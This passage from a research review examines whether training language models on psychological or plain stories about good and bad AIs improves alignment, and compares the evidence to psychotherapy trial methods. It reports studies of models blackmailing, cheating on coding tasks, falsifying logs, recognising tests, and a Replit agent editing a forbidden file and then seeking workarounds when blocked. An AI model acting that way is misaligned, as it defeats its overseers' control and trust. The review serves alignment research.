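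The steered model became more exploitative and callous but no more deceptive. It would take credit for a team's work but wouldn't hide a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected the model more strongly against lying than against exploitation or callousness. The two deception questions provide reasonable evidence, though two is a small number. Their lying game adds little, because the model gave the same answers even when they told it to be Machiavellian. When they swapped the payoffs, it still sent the second message, so its choice may not have depended on who would profit. The paper's own figures contradict the claim that the three features strengthen one another. Used separately, the features raised the score for dark choices by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, a total of 0.85, but together they raised it by 0.77.

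### From a concept to a cause

Even a perfect steering experiment would leave open what training data does. Steering adds a direction v to the model's activations h, whereas training changes its weights θ:

steering: h → h + αv, with θ unchanged

training: θ → θ′

The first can show that activity along v affects behaviour, but not that a set of stories changes behaviour through v. A large model almost certainly has features for the shadow, because its training data includes writing about Jung, just as it has features for lighthouses. The existence of these features doesn't show that stories about either subject make a model safer.

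The two Dark Triad studies suggest that answers can change a model's behaviour in fine-tuning without being useful for finding features. Berg and Lulla first looked for features using blunt answers such as "strongly agree", and found no useful difference between dark and kind responses. They found one only with longer answers. Yet the earlier study had fine-tuned models, including Llama-3.3-70B, on such blunt answers, and this changed the models' behaviour.

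To test whether training worked through a particular direction, a researcher can remove that direction from the trained model and see whether the new behaviour disappears. Li and colleagues did this with a model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the "misalignment direction" found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Both directions had the same name and came from the same base model, so a direction's name is a poor guide to what it does.

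Researchers can also change a concept first and then see how that affects training. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. They then repeated their inoculation experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters, but replaced the instruction to speak Spanish with "You are Bob." This worked about as well. The name had no such effect before the model learned the association, so in this case the association changed what the model learned from the data.

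Researchers could run a Jungian version by training one copy of a model on Jung's account of the shadow and another on an equally long account of an unrelated theory, then giving both the same stories of shadow integration. If the first copy improved more, knowing the theory would have made the stories more effective. Even then, plain stories about an honest AI might activate the same features and improve both copies just as much.

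## Stories about good and bad AIs that use no psychology

Several teams have trained models on texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs without using any psychological theory. Their results are the baseline that a psychological dataset has to beat.

Most of this work began with a worry that science fiction could teach models to misbehave. The internet contains many stories and essays in which AIs deceive people and seize power. A model learns from them what AIs are like, later learns that it is an AI, and may then act like the AIs in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, training on enough stories about good AIs should make a model behave better.

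### More good AIs or more bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied the text about AIs in the training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most of the text about AI, which was about 9% of the data. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

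The documents resemble research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. They also explain why the AI rejected the other option, so the good AIs often consider something harmful before deciding against it. This is close to the plot of shadow integration, although the documents don't draw on Jung.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offer an AI a good action and a bad one. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers took 2,671 of the questions from articles and interviews about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. They took the other 1,503 from a textbook and wrote no documents about those.

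The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column shows the results after all the models had gone through the same further assistant training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
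| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding documents about good AIs helped far more than removing text about AI. The bad-AI and good-AI models were trained on similar amounts of the same kind of document, on the same subjects, so the gap between 51% and 9% must come mainly from what the AIs in the documents chose to do. This is good evidence for the content claim, and the similar gap on the textbook questions shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

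The 45% starting rate of the model trained on ordinary web text is close to chance, though. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time. This model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position, which pushes the rate towards 50%. The good-AI documents may have given it a preference for good actions when it hardly had one either way, which is easier than reversing an existing preference for harmful ones.

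The questions are also close to the training data. For each article question, the good-AI model was trained on about 2,800 documents on the same dilemma. Even the textbook questions ask what an AI would do in a crisis, which is what the documents describe. A model of this size can't use tools over many steps, so the researchers could not test whether it would act on its answers.

The last column shows that, after assistant training, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, and Li and colleagues explained their results with 4chan posts the same way. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad-AI documents only in midtraining, the model made bad choices 45% of the time after assistant training, so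 the same kind of document helped or harmed depending on when the model read it. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and they could afford only one run of each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The good-AI documents also slightly changed the model's personality, although they were about AI safety, not traits. Before assistant training, the model scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than one trained on ordinary text. Assistant training removed most of these differences. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

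### OpenAI's three arms

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a far more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the good-AI documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 of the bad-AI documents. They left this step out for the third.

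All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

The tests came in three groups, each less like the documents than the one before.

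| Tests | Good-AI against bad-AI documents | Either set against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | Good-AI documents did better | Good-AI documents did better, bad-AI documents did worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one win each on the others | Both did as well or better on every test |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

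The multiple-choice results agree with those of Tice and colleagues, though the gaps were smaller and all three models usually chose the good action.

The chat tests covered a wider range of behaviour. One measured how well the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and another used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. The arm with good-AI documents did better than the arm with bad-AI documents on a blackmail test, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On both of these tests, the document arms did substantially better than the arm with no documents.

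In the agentic tests, the model acted on its own. Some gave it a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others set programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The good-AI model did best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs but worst at checking long documents. Averaged over all these tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

### Why the bad-AI arm matters

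On most of OpenAI's chat tests, documents about AIs that lie and sabotage helped about as much as documents about good AIs, so examples of good behaviour can't explain those results. Without the bad-AI arm, OpenAI could have concluded that such examples make a model behave well, because the good-AI model matched or beat the model trained without either set of documents on every chat test.

The reasoning is easier to follow with some invented scores. Say a model scores 60 on a chat test without the documents (N), 70 after the good-AI documents (G) and 69 after the bad-AI documents (B). Let s be the benefit that both sets share, g the additional benefit of good examples and b the harm done by bad ones. Then:

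G − N = s + g = 10

B − N = s − b = 9

G − B = g + b = 1

The first line alone can't separate s from g, but the third removes s. If bad examples are harmful or have no effect, g can be at most 1, and at least 9 of the 10 points come from something the two sets share.

The assumption that bad examples don't help could be wrong. A model might learn from them what to avoid, as people do from cautionary tales, in which case b would be negative. This is plausible because the bad-AI documents beat the good ones on the well-being test. Either way, we can't attribute the whole gain to the good examples.

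OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document help because they are about AIs that could misbehave, which may make misbehaviour more salient to the model whether or not the AIs in them misbehave. The researchers also speculate that this salience helps the model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the arm with no documents lacks both the subject of AI misbehaviour and 340 million tokens of training. A fourth arm, with the same number of documents about bridge inspections, would separate the effects of the two. If the bridge documents also raised the chat scores, salience would not explain the increase.

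The researchers also mention that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AIs facing temptation may well recognise when it is in a similar situation. They also note that they tried only one kind of document, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that adding documents earlier, during pretraining, might have a more lasting effect.

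Training on Anthropic's stories about an AI with good mental health reduced blackmail, but so did training on documents without any psychology in OpenAI's test. The good-AI documents worked best, but even the bad-AI documents did not make blackmail more common than in a model trained on neither. So a fall in blackmail after training on psychological stories is only weak evidence that the psychology caused it.

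### Rewritten novels and benevolent angels

The documents in these two experiments are mostly short and to the point. Longer fiction, which is closer to what de Guzman and Anthropic used, has had disappointing results.

Aaron Silverbook, of the Hyperstition AI project, used AI to write about 5,000 novels that retell well-known plots. In his *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Silverbook borrowed existing plots because models that invent their own tend to lose track of the story. He supplied a summary of each book's beginning, middle and end, and added three random storytelling conventions for variety.

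His next corpus was meant for a different strategy, proposed by Alex Turner, a researcher who has written about self-fulfilling misalignment. Stories about good AIs have to compete with all the existing stories about bad ones, so Turner suggested giving the model a new identity with no bad reputation. Developers would train it on stories about an invented kind of being that is always good, then tell it that it is one of these beings.

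*Special Persona Training*, the project's second progress report, describes the resulting 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, about angelic beings who never waver in helping people. The stories are set in places such as ancient Egypt, Song Dynasty China and America during the Great Depression. The being may be an adviser, a village elder or a member of the household, and each story dramatises three principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Some principles were hard to dramatise. A story about avoiding racism seemed to need a very racist villain, and one about preventing human extinction seemed to need a villain trying to cause it.

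Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, tested both corpora during midtraining. It used 5,219 novels (881 million tokens) and 28,872 of the angel stories (346 million tokens). The being's name was a new token, so it carried no associations from earlier training.

The paper reports these two tests in an appendix and shows the rates only in a chart. According to its text, both kinds of fiction did much worse than the good-AI documents. The model trained on the angel stories made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, but only when its prompt said it was one of the beings. The progress report calls this result "mildly positive".

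Even that may overstate the effect of the stories, because the comparison changes two things. The researchers had removed text about AI from the angel model's training data but not from the ordinary model's. In their main experiment, removing this text alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. The natural control is the filtered model without the stories, given the same prompt about being one of the beings. Only an improvement over that model's rate could be credited to the stories.

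Tice and colleagues give several possible reasons why fiction did poorly. Most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, while the documents are entirely about the AI's decision. The documents also resemble the test questions, and a model of 6.9 billion weights may be too small to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn to a dilemma in a data centre.

The progress report ends similarly, with its author more pessimistic about fiction and suspecting that dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good would work better. The paper had listed that comparison as future work, using documents about the beings generated in the same way as those about AIs. The author's next idea is to try the equivalent of a very repetitive cartoon for toddlers.

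Fiction can be useful, as Anthropic's constitution stories showed with larger models. But plain stories may be too weak a baseline for testing psychological ones. A set of Jungian stories that outperformed an equally long set of plain stories might still do worse than plain articles.

### Animal welfare against urban density

Unlike OpenAI's test, a small study of compassion for animals includes a control set with an equal number of documents on another subject. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write memos, research abstracts, news reports and similar texts. These present concern for animals as something that competent institutions and AI systems naturally show, and they contain no instructions to care about animals.

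For the control, the researchers used the same process to produce documents about urban density. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 2,700 animal documents and another on the urban documents. They then trained both copies on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers.

The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park and asks for strategies. Another language model grades the answer on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful alternatives. The animal model scored 55.7% and the urban model 44.8%, an 11-point difference that would be very unlikely by chance alone (p ≈ 0.001).

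An appendix explains the choice of control. One concern was that almost any training raises the score. The base version of Llama 3.1 scores only about 10% because it is bad at answering questions of any kind, and training on ordinary questions and answers raises this to between 17% and 20%. A comparison with an untrained model would therefore not separate gains in compassion from gains due to practice. The urban documents give the control model the same amount of practice with the same kind of prose.

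The other concern was politics. Brazilek and Tidmarsh regard both animal welfare and urban density as left-wing causes. If they had used a politically neutral subject for comparison, they could not have ruled out that the animal documents moved the model to the left in general and changed its answers about animals only as a consequence.

The matching also guards against a possible bias that the appendix doesn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, and it may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. In a separate comparison, models trained on animal documents by Gemini scored 46.7%, while those trained on documents by Grok and Claude scored 37.3% and 38.4%. The researchers think Gemini produced better training data, but biased judging could also explain the lead. Since Gemini wrote both the animal and the urban documents, any such bias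 should largely cancel out of the 11-point difference.

The control can't show which part of the animal documents mattered. They also discuss welfare, harm and careful decisions, which may not be prominent in a text about housing. The model trained on them also showed more compassion for people in a second test, although the documents never mentioned people's welfare. It may therefore have learned a general concern for others. If so, stories about kind nurses might have raised the ANIMA score too. The researchers call for a comparison with documents about human welfare. Anthropic's mental-health stories have the same problem.

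The researchers acknowledge that they made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and that some of their experiments had only one training run per condition. The size of the difference is also hard to interpret, because a gap in points may not be proportional to a gap in behaviour. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* examined version 2.0 of the benchmark, under its former name, and found that models of very different quality scored between about 0.56 and 0.84. The researchers' own scores covered a wider range, however, which suggests that they used a different version.

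### Will later training erase the effect?

Sceptics doubt that any of this matters for the models people use. Critics have accused the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of making its own predictions come true by publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI develops goals that its developers didn't intend. One of the test questions in *Alignment Pretraining* comes from that scenario. Before that paper appeared, the group replied that pretraining text has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude's training data includes stories about the Terminator, but Claude behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. When it does misbehave, for example by flattering users, the cause is more often what later training rewarded.

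The group expects this imbalance to grow as developers devote more computing power to reinforcement learning. An AI trained mostly by solving hard problems may come to prioritize success above all else, regardless of the stories in its training. As evidence, the group cites an agent on the programming platform Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone, then looked for workarounds when Replit blocked its access.

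The group also discusses evidence for the other side. Anthropic researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on fake documents saying it never does. The first version cheated more, but every kind of later training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The group concludes that a prediction about AI becomes self-fulfilling only when it is very prominent in the training and little is done afterwards to correct it.

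One reader objected that later training can't cover every situation, and that in an unfamiliar one a model may revert to acting like characters in its pretraining data. The reader's example was a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, like a scheming flatterer in a play. Kutasov and colleagues explained Claude's blackmail similarly.

The results from *Alignment Pretraining* are a partial answer to the sceptics, because the good-AI model stayed well ahead after training on 2.15 million conversations and then on preferences. But OpenAI's training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not use, and most of the difference between models trained on good-AI and bad-AI documents disappeared.

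Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that it can take very little to reverse the effect. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one version of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair but sometimes expensive charter, and another version on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 example assignments in which the two principles lead to the same choice. In tests where the principles conflict, each version mostly followed the principle described in its training documents.

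The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle.

| Documents | Followed them after neutral examples | After 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

In conversation, the charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A model could likewise keep talking about a shadow after the idea had stopped affecting its behaviour.

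Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and assigning crews has little to do with honesty or blackmail. Principles that developers later reinforce may also hold up better than ones they contradict. When the researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in the later examples, having read about the charter helped the model follow the other two, though not reliably. It followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model that had read unrelated text.

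In the animal study, the subject of the documents still made a difference after 5,000 unrelated training examples, but their format no longer did. Right after training, a model that had read documents about animals scored 76.8%, while one trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40.4%. After the unrelated examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, even though the documents had contained about 27 times as many tokens relevant to compassion. The 11-point lead over the urban-density model, which shows the effect of subject, was also measured after 5,000 unrelated examples.

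Whether one more scenario makes a difference, which sceptics doubt, also depends on the size of the dataset and when in training the model sees it. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice, including 100 in which the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories only. It never did so when the user stayed polite. The 100 stories had this effect even though they contained no AIs, but they made up 1.7% of a small dataset used at the end of training. They might have had no effect among hundreds of billions of tokens.

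If material added late in training is easy to overwrite, developers could add it earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining data. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the preceding passage in light of a written constitution. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, adding the comments either from the beginning or only in midtraining.

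The early comments worked much better for values. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the model with early comments did 19 percentage points better than the one with late comments, which did no better than a model with no comments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, adding documents late achieved most of the benefit. Late comments were at least as good as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

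Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but those with early comments stayed ahead of the others. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

The wording of the comments also mattered. Third-person comments did little to help a smaller model follow the constitution. This fits the LessWrong author's preference for first-person accounts, but the values here came from a constitution, not a theory of the psyche. Minder and colleagues do not yet know whether the early advantage survives reinforcement learning.

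## How psychotherapy research tests whether the theory matters

Clinical researchers have argued about a version of the framework claim since the 1930s. When a depressed patient recovers in cognitive therapy, the therapist may believe that learning to correct gloomy thoughts caused the recovery. But the patient also spent hours with an attentive expert who expected the treatment to work, and that might have been enough to cause it.

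### What all therapies share

The psychologist Saul Rosenzweig suspected in 1936 that therapists were often wrong about what had helped their patients, because therapies based on different theories seemed to work about equally well. He wrote that every therapy contains unrecognised factors, perhaps "even more important than those being purposely employed" (quoted in McAleavey and Castonguay, 2015). He compared the therapies to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo announces that everybody has won. Researchers still call the finding of equal results the Dodo bird verdict.

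*The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes how others developed this idea. In 1961 Jerome Frank named four common factors: a working relationship, an explanation that makes the treatment credible, a structured set of procedures, and a setting that people associate with healing. The most developed version is Bruce Wampold's contextual model. In this model, patient and therapist first form a basic bond. Therapy then helps because the patient has a genuine relationship with a caring person, gains hope from an explanation of the problem, and starts doing healthier things.

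Frank and Wampold both think that what a therapist does matters. "My position is not that technique is irrelevant to outcome," Frank wrote. In Wampold's model, techniques give patients a reason for hope and something useful to do. Patients have to find the theory behind the techniques convincing, but it need not be true.

Defenders of specific techniques think of therapy more as doctors think of drugs. In their view, cognitive therapy works by changing harmful beliefs, so it should help a patient who has such beliefs more than a therapy that leaves them alone. They also object to lumping all therapies together. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* argues that asking whether psychotherapy works in general is like asking whether drugs do. A researcher can test a particular technique for a phobia, just as one can test paracetamol for headaches. There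 are more than 500 approaches to psychotherapy, so an average across them could easily hide a few techniques that work for the reasons their inventors gave.

People on both sides have tried to estimate how much each factor contributes to patients' improvement. A popular pie chart from 1992 attributes 30% to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, and the rest to placebo effects and events outside therapy, but Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these figures are rough impressions with no empirical support.

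### Grünbaum's definition of a placebo

To settle the argument, researchers first have to decide which parts of a treatment belong to its theory. Grünbaum, the critic of Freud, proposed a way to do this in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry* (1986). In his account, as Holman (2015) explains, a theory divides a treatment into characteristic factors, which should produce the improvement if the theory is right, and incidental factors, which are the rest. The treatment is a placebo for a particular disorder if its characteristic factors have no effect on that disorder. For example, sugar pills are the usual example of a placebo, but sugar effectively treats low blood sugar.

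Whether a therapy counts as a placebo also depends on the theory. If a therapy relieves depression only because the therapist is sympathetic, it is a placebo under a theory that treats sympathy as incidental, but a genuine treatment under one in which sympathy heals. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* discusses the provocative claim that psychotherapy as a whole is a placebo. This claim combines Grünbaum's definition with the research on common factors.

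The definition also applies to training data. Suppose that every story in a dataset shows an AI admitting to a dark impulse of its own and then declining a harmful request. For a Jungian, the admission is characteristic, while the refusal and the polite prose are incidental. If a model trained on the stories resists jailbreaks only because they contain so many refusals, the dataset is a placebo with respect to Jungian theory, even though the resistance is real.

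### Attention without the technique

In an attention-placebo trial, researchers randomly assign patients to either the therapy or the same number of hours with somebody who listens kindly but uses none of the therapy's techniques. Since both groups get attention, a difference in their outcomes should come from the techniques.

Researchers usually report the difference as an effect size, d, measured against the variation among patients. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) cites an average of 0.48 for therapies compared with placebos, a moderate effect.

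How strongly this supports specific techniques depends on how convincing the placebo was. The therapists know which treatment they are giving, and patients in the placebo group may notice that their therapist is listening kindly but has no plan. The real therapy may then do better because it inspires more hope, which is a common factor. Critics call the worst of these controls "intent-to-fail" treatments. The vacuum cleaner manual in the experiment on GPT-4's anxiety was a similarly weak control.

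### Taking a therapy apart

A dismantling trial avoids the hollow control by comparing a full therapy with the same therapy minus one part. The best-known example, *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996), tested Aaron Beck's theory that therapists relieve depression by changing patients' deepest beliefs about themselves.

The researchers first divided the therapy into three parts. Behavioural activation gets patients to do rewarding things again, the second part teaches them to question the gloomy thoughts that come to mind automatically, and the third works on their deeper beliefs. The researchers then randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments.

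| Treatment | Activation | Automatic thoughts | Deeper beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | Yes | No | No |
| Partial therapy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full therapy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups improved about equally, both by the end of treatment and at follow-up. If Beck was right, the patients in the last row should have done best. Jacobson's group later reported that activation alone had prevented relapse as effectively as the full therapy over two years.

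The result counts against Beck's explanation of why his therapy works, although the therapy did well. It doesn't show that common factors alone explain the patients' improvement, because every patient received activation, which is also a specific technique. Bell and colleagues make the same point with an analogy to cancer treatment. If chemotherapy and radiation together worked no better than either alone, nobody would conclude that patients recover because of the doctor's kindness.

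Later studies suggest that activation does matter. Cuijpers and colleagues describe three trials that compared cognitive techniques alone with the same techniques plus activation. Together, the trials showed a significant benefit from adding activation. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) report in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy* that a 2006 trial suggested activation works better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but that nobody had replicated the finding.

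Dismantling trials can also mislead because patients often improve most in the first weeks, so whichever part of the treatment comes first tends to look effective and the later parts tend to look unnecessary. Two parts may also work only in combination, in which case removing one also removes the benefit of the other.

### Comparing two credible therapies

Researchers can also compare two complete therapies based on different theories. They choose two that therapists use in practice, have trained therapists deliver each one, and randomly assign patients to one or the other. Wampold calls such therapies "bona fide" to distinguish them from control treatments that nobody expected to work. If one theory is right about what causes the disorder and the other is wrong, patients who receive the therapy based on the right theory should usually improve more.

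Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, pooled many such comparisons and found differences scattered evenly around zero. An average of zero would prove little, because the analyst has to choose which direction counts as positive. In a trial comparing Jungian with cognitive therapy, for example, a better result for Jungian therapy could be recorded as either a positive or a negative difference. If the analyst chooses at random, the average will be close to zero however much the therapies differ. Real differences would still scatter the results more widely than chance does, but Wampold and colleagues found no such extra scatter.

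Comparing only credible, or bona fide, therapies can change a result. One meta-analysis found that cognitive therapy for depression beat other therapies, but its advantage disappeared when Wampold and others compared it only with bona fide ones. Some differences remain even between bona fide therapies. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 11 comparisons for post-traumatic stress, patients did better with eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which they recall a trauma while moving their eyes from side to side, than with cognitive behavioural therapy. The gap was 0.43.

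Even equal results would not prove that therapies work through the features they share. Depression affects thoughts, behaviour and relationships, and an improvement in one may spread to the others. Two therapies could therefore produce the same result in different ways, each for the reason its theory gives. Similarly, two datasets that improve a model equally may do so for different reasons.

### What the component studies add up to

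Two large meta-analyses included both dismantling trials and additive trials, in which researchers add a part to an existing therapy. *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) covered 27 comparisons from the 1990s. Bell and colleagues covered 66 studies with 3,244 patients and analysed the two designs separately. Cuijpers and colleagues also report a smaller analysis of 16 studies on depression. In the table, a positive number means patients did better with the fuller treatment.

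| Studies | Average d | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold, both designs | −0.20 | No |
| Bell and colleagues, dismantling | 0.01 | No |
| Bell and colleagues, additive, end of treatment | 0.14 | Yes |
| Bell and colleagues, additive, at follow-up | 0.28 | Yes |
| Cuijpers and colleagues, depression only | 0.21 | Yes |

Ahn and Wampold concluded that the benefits of therapy probably come from common factors. Bell and colleagues' results fit that view less well, since adding a component to a therapy helped slightly with the problem the therapy targeted. Extra time in therapy doesn't seem to explain this, because the benefit at the end of treatment was nearly identical in trials that added sessions (0.143) and trials that kept the number equal (0.145). The larger benefit at follow-up is less certain, because a later reanalysis with different methods did not reproduce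 it.

The two meta-analyses contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Ahn and Wampold's confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.15, so their data can't rule out a benefit of 0.14.

### Too few patients

Cuijpers and colleagues think that neither side can win with trials of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

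n ≈ 15.7 / d²

For depression, Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that patients would notice a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, which a trial would need about 270 patients per group to detect. The studies in Bell and colleagues' analysis averaged 23 patients per group, enough to detect only differences above about 0.8, far more than we should expect from one part of a therapy. Jacobson's trial, with about 50 patients per group, could reliably detect only differences above 0.56.

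In the 16 depression studies, every trial except one had fewer than a fifth of the patients it needed. The exception, which added training in emotion regulation to cognitive behavioural therapy, found a benefit. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

Pooling small trials reduces the effect of chance, but the trials test different parts of therapy, and a few parts may be essential while the rest are useless. Ahn and Wampold anticipated this objection and noted that their results varied no more than chance would predict, though they conceded that their test for extra variation could be weak. If one part in five adds 0.5 and the others add nothing, the average benefit would be only 0.1, and a rough calculation suggests that with 27 comparisons and 23 patients per group, the test would miss the variation about half the time.

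Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. More trials that compare a therapy with an inactive control won't do much to settle this. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* (2025) reports that nearly all trials of psychosocial treatments still use such controls, and that dismantling studies are lacking.

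### Researchers who prefer one therapy

Trials also tend to favour the therapy that the researchers believe in, a pattern known as researcher allegiance. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. The standard conversion gives an effect size of:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.52 / 0.966 ≈ 0.54

That is larger than any average benefit in the table above. Researchers may give their preferred therapy better-trained therapists or more supervision, perhaps without noticing. But they may also prefer a therapy because they have seen good evidence for it. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

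Allegiance may explain why additive and dismantling trials disagree, since researchers tend to find what they expect. They usually add a part to a therapy because they expect it to help, and often remove one because they suspect it is useless.

Experiments on training data offer the same opportunities. Someone who believes in Jung may revise the shadow stories many more times than the comparison stories. De Guzman also judged his own models' replies.

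### Purple hats

Suppose a therapist wears a purple hat while treating phobias with exposure, an effective method in which patients gradually face what they fear. The patients improve more than people on a waiting list, and the therapist announces a new purple hat therapy. The trial is sound, but its result supports only the exposure. Two psychologists coined the term "purple hat therapy" in 2003 for treatments whose proponents add something implausible to an established method and credit the addition for the results.

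*Purple hat therapies* (Rosen and McLean, 2023) gives EMDR as an example, with exposure as the effective part and the eye movements as the hat. In the ten EMDR dismantling trials in Bell and colleagues' analysis, removing a part made practically no difference (d = −0.02). Many of the researchers who ran those trials apparently set out to debunk the eye movements, so their allegiance may have influenced the results. The margin of error is also about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, so a small benefit is still possible.

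EMDR's lead over cognitive behavioural therapy is a result for the whole treatment, so it doesn't show that the eye movements help. A treatment can outperform others even if its most distinctive feature does nothing. Jungian stories could likewise outperform every other dataset because they contain unusually good examples of an AI declining harmful requests, even if the concept of the shadow contributes nothing.

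### Where the comparison with model training fails

Clinical researchers need hundreds of patients mainly because patients differ. Some would have recovered anyway, and nobody can return a patient to the first day of a depression and try another therapy. A researcher can start every training run from an identical copy of the same model. Only the chance variation between runs remains. If s is the typical size of that variation and Δ is the difference to detect, the earlier formula becomes:

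runs per arm ≈ 15.7 × (s / Δ)²

If the standard deviation of defence rates between runs is 5 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about four runs per arm, or five or six in practice because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from so few runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 98 runs per arm. Researchers could therefore detect a large effect of a framework with few runs, but they might not be able to do enough runs to detect a small one.

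Only separate training runs count towards these numbers, not repeated questions to one model. Even separate runs all start from the same model, so twenty runs of GPT-2 XL are like a clinical trial on twenty copies of one patient. The result may not hold for other models.

The second difference is that a model has no expectations about its treatment. During fine-tuning it has no information about the experiment or which arm it is in, and it has no therapist to trust. Two of Wampold's three routes to improvement therefore have no direct counterpart, and the Dodo bird verdict gives no reason to expect that all well-written datasets will work equally well. If they do, the cause must be in the texts or the training.

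Text can still give a model something like an expectation, though. If the Jungian documents contain the claim that AIs which integrate their shadow become trustworthy, the model may learn to behave like a trustworthy AI from that claim alone. The comparison documents would need an equally flattering claim about the AIs they describe. Models can also learn to recognise tests, as OpenAI's researchers suspected theirs had, and one dataset may teach this better than another.

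Finally, researchers can train a model on text that would be unethical or impossible to use as therapy. A clinic can't tell depressed patients that facing their dark side will destroy them, but a researcher can write stories in which shadow integration makes an AI worse and test whether the model's behaviour follows them. OpenAI's documents about treacherous AIs were a control of this kind. Researchers can also leave out ingredients that no therapist could, such as a sympathetic listener or kindness.

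## The comparisons that would isolate a psychological framework

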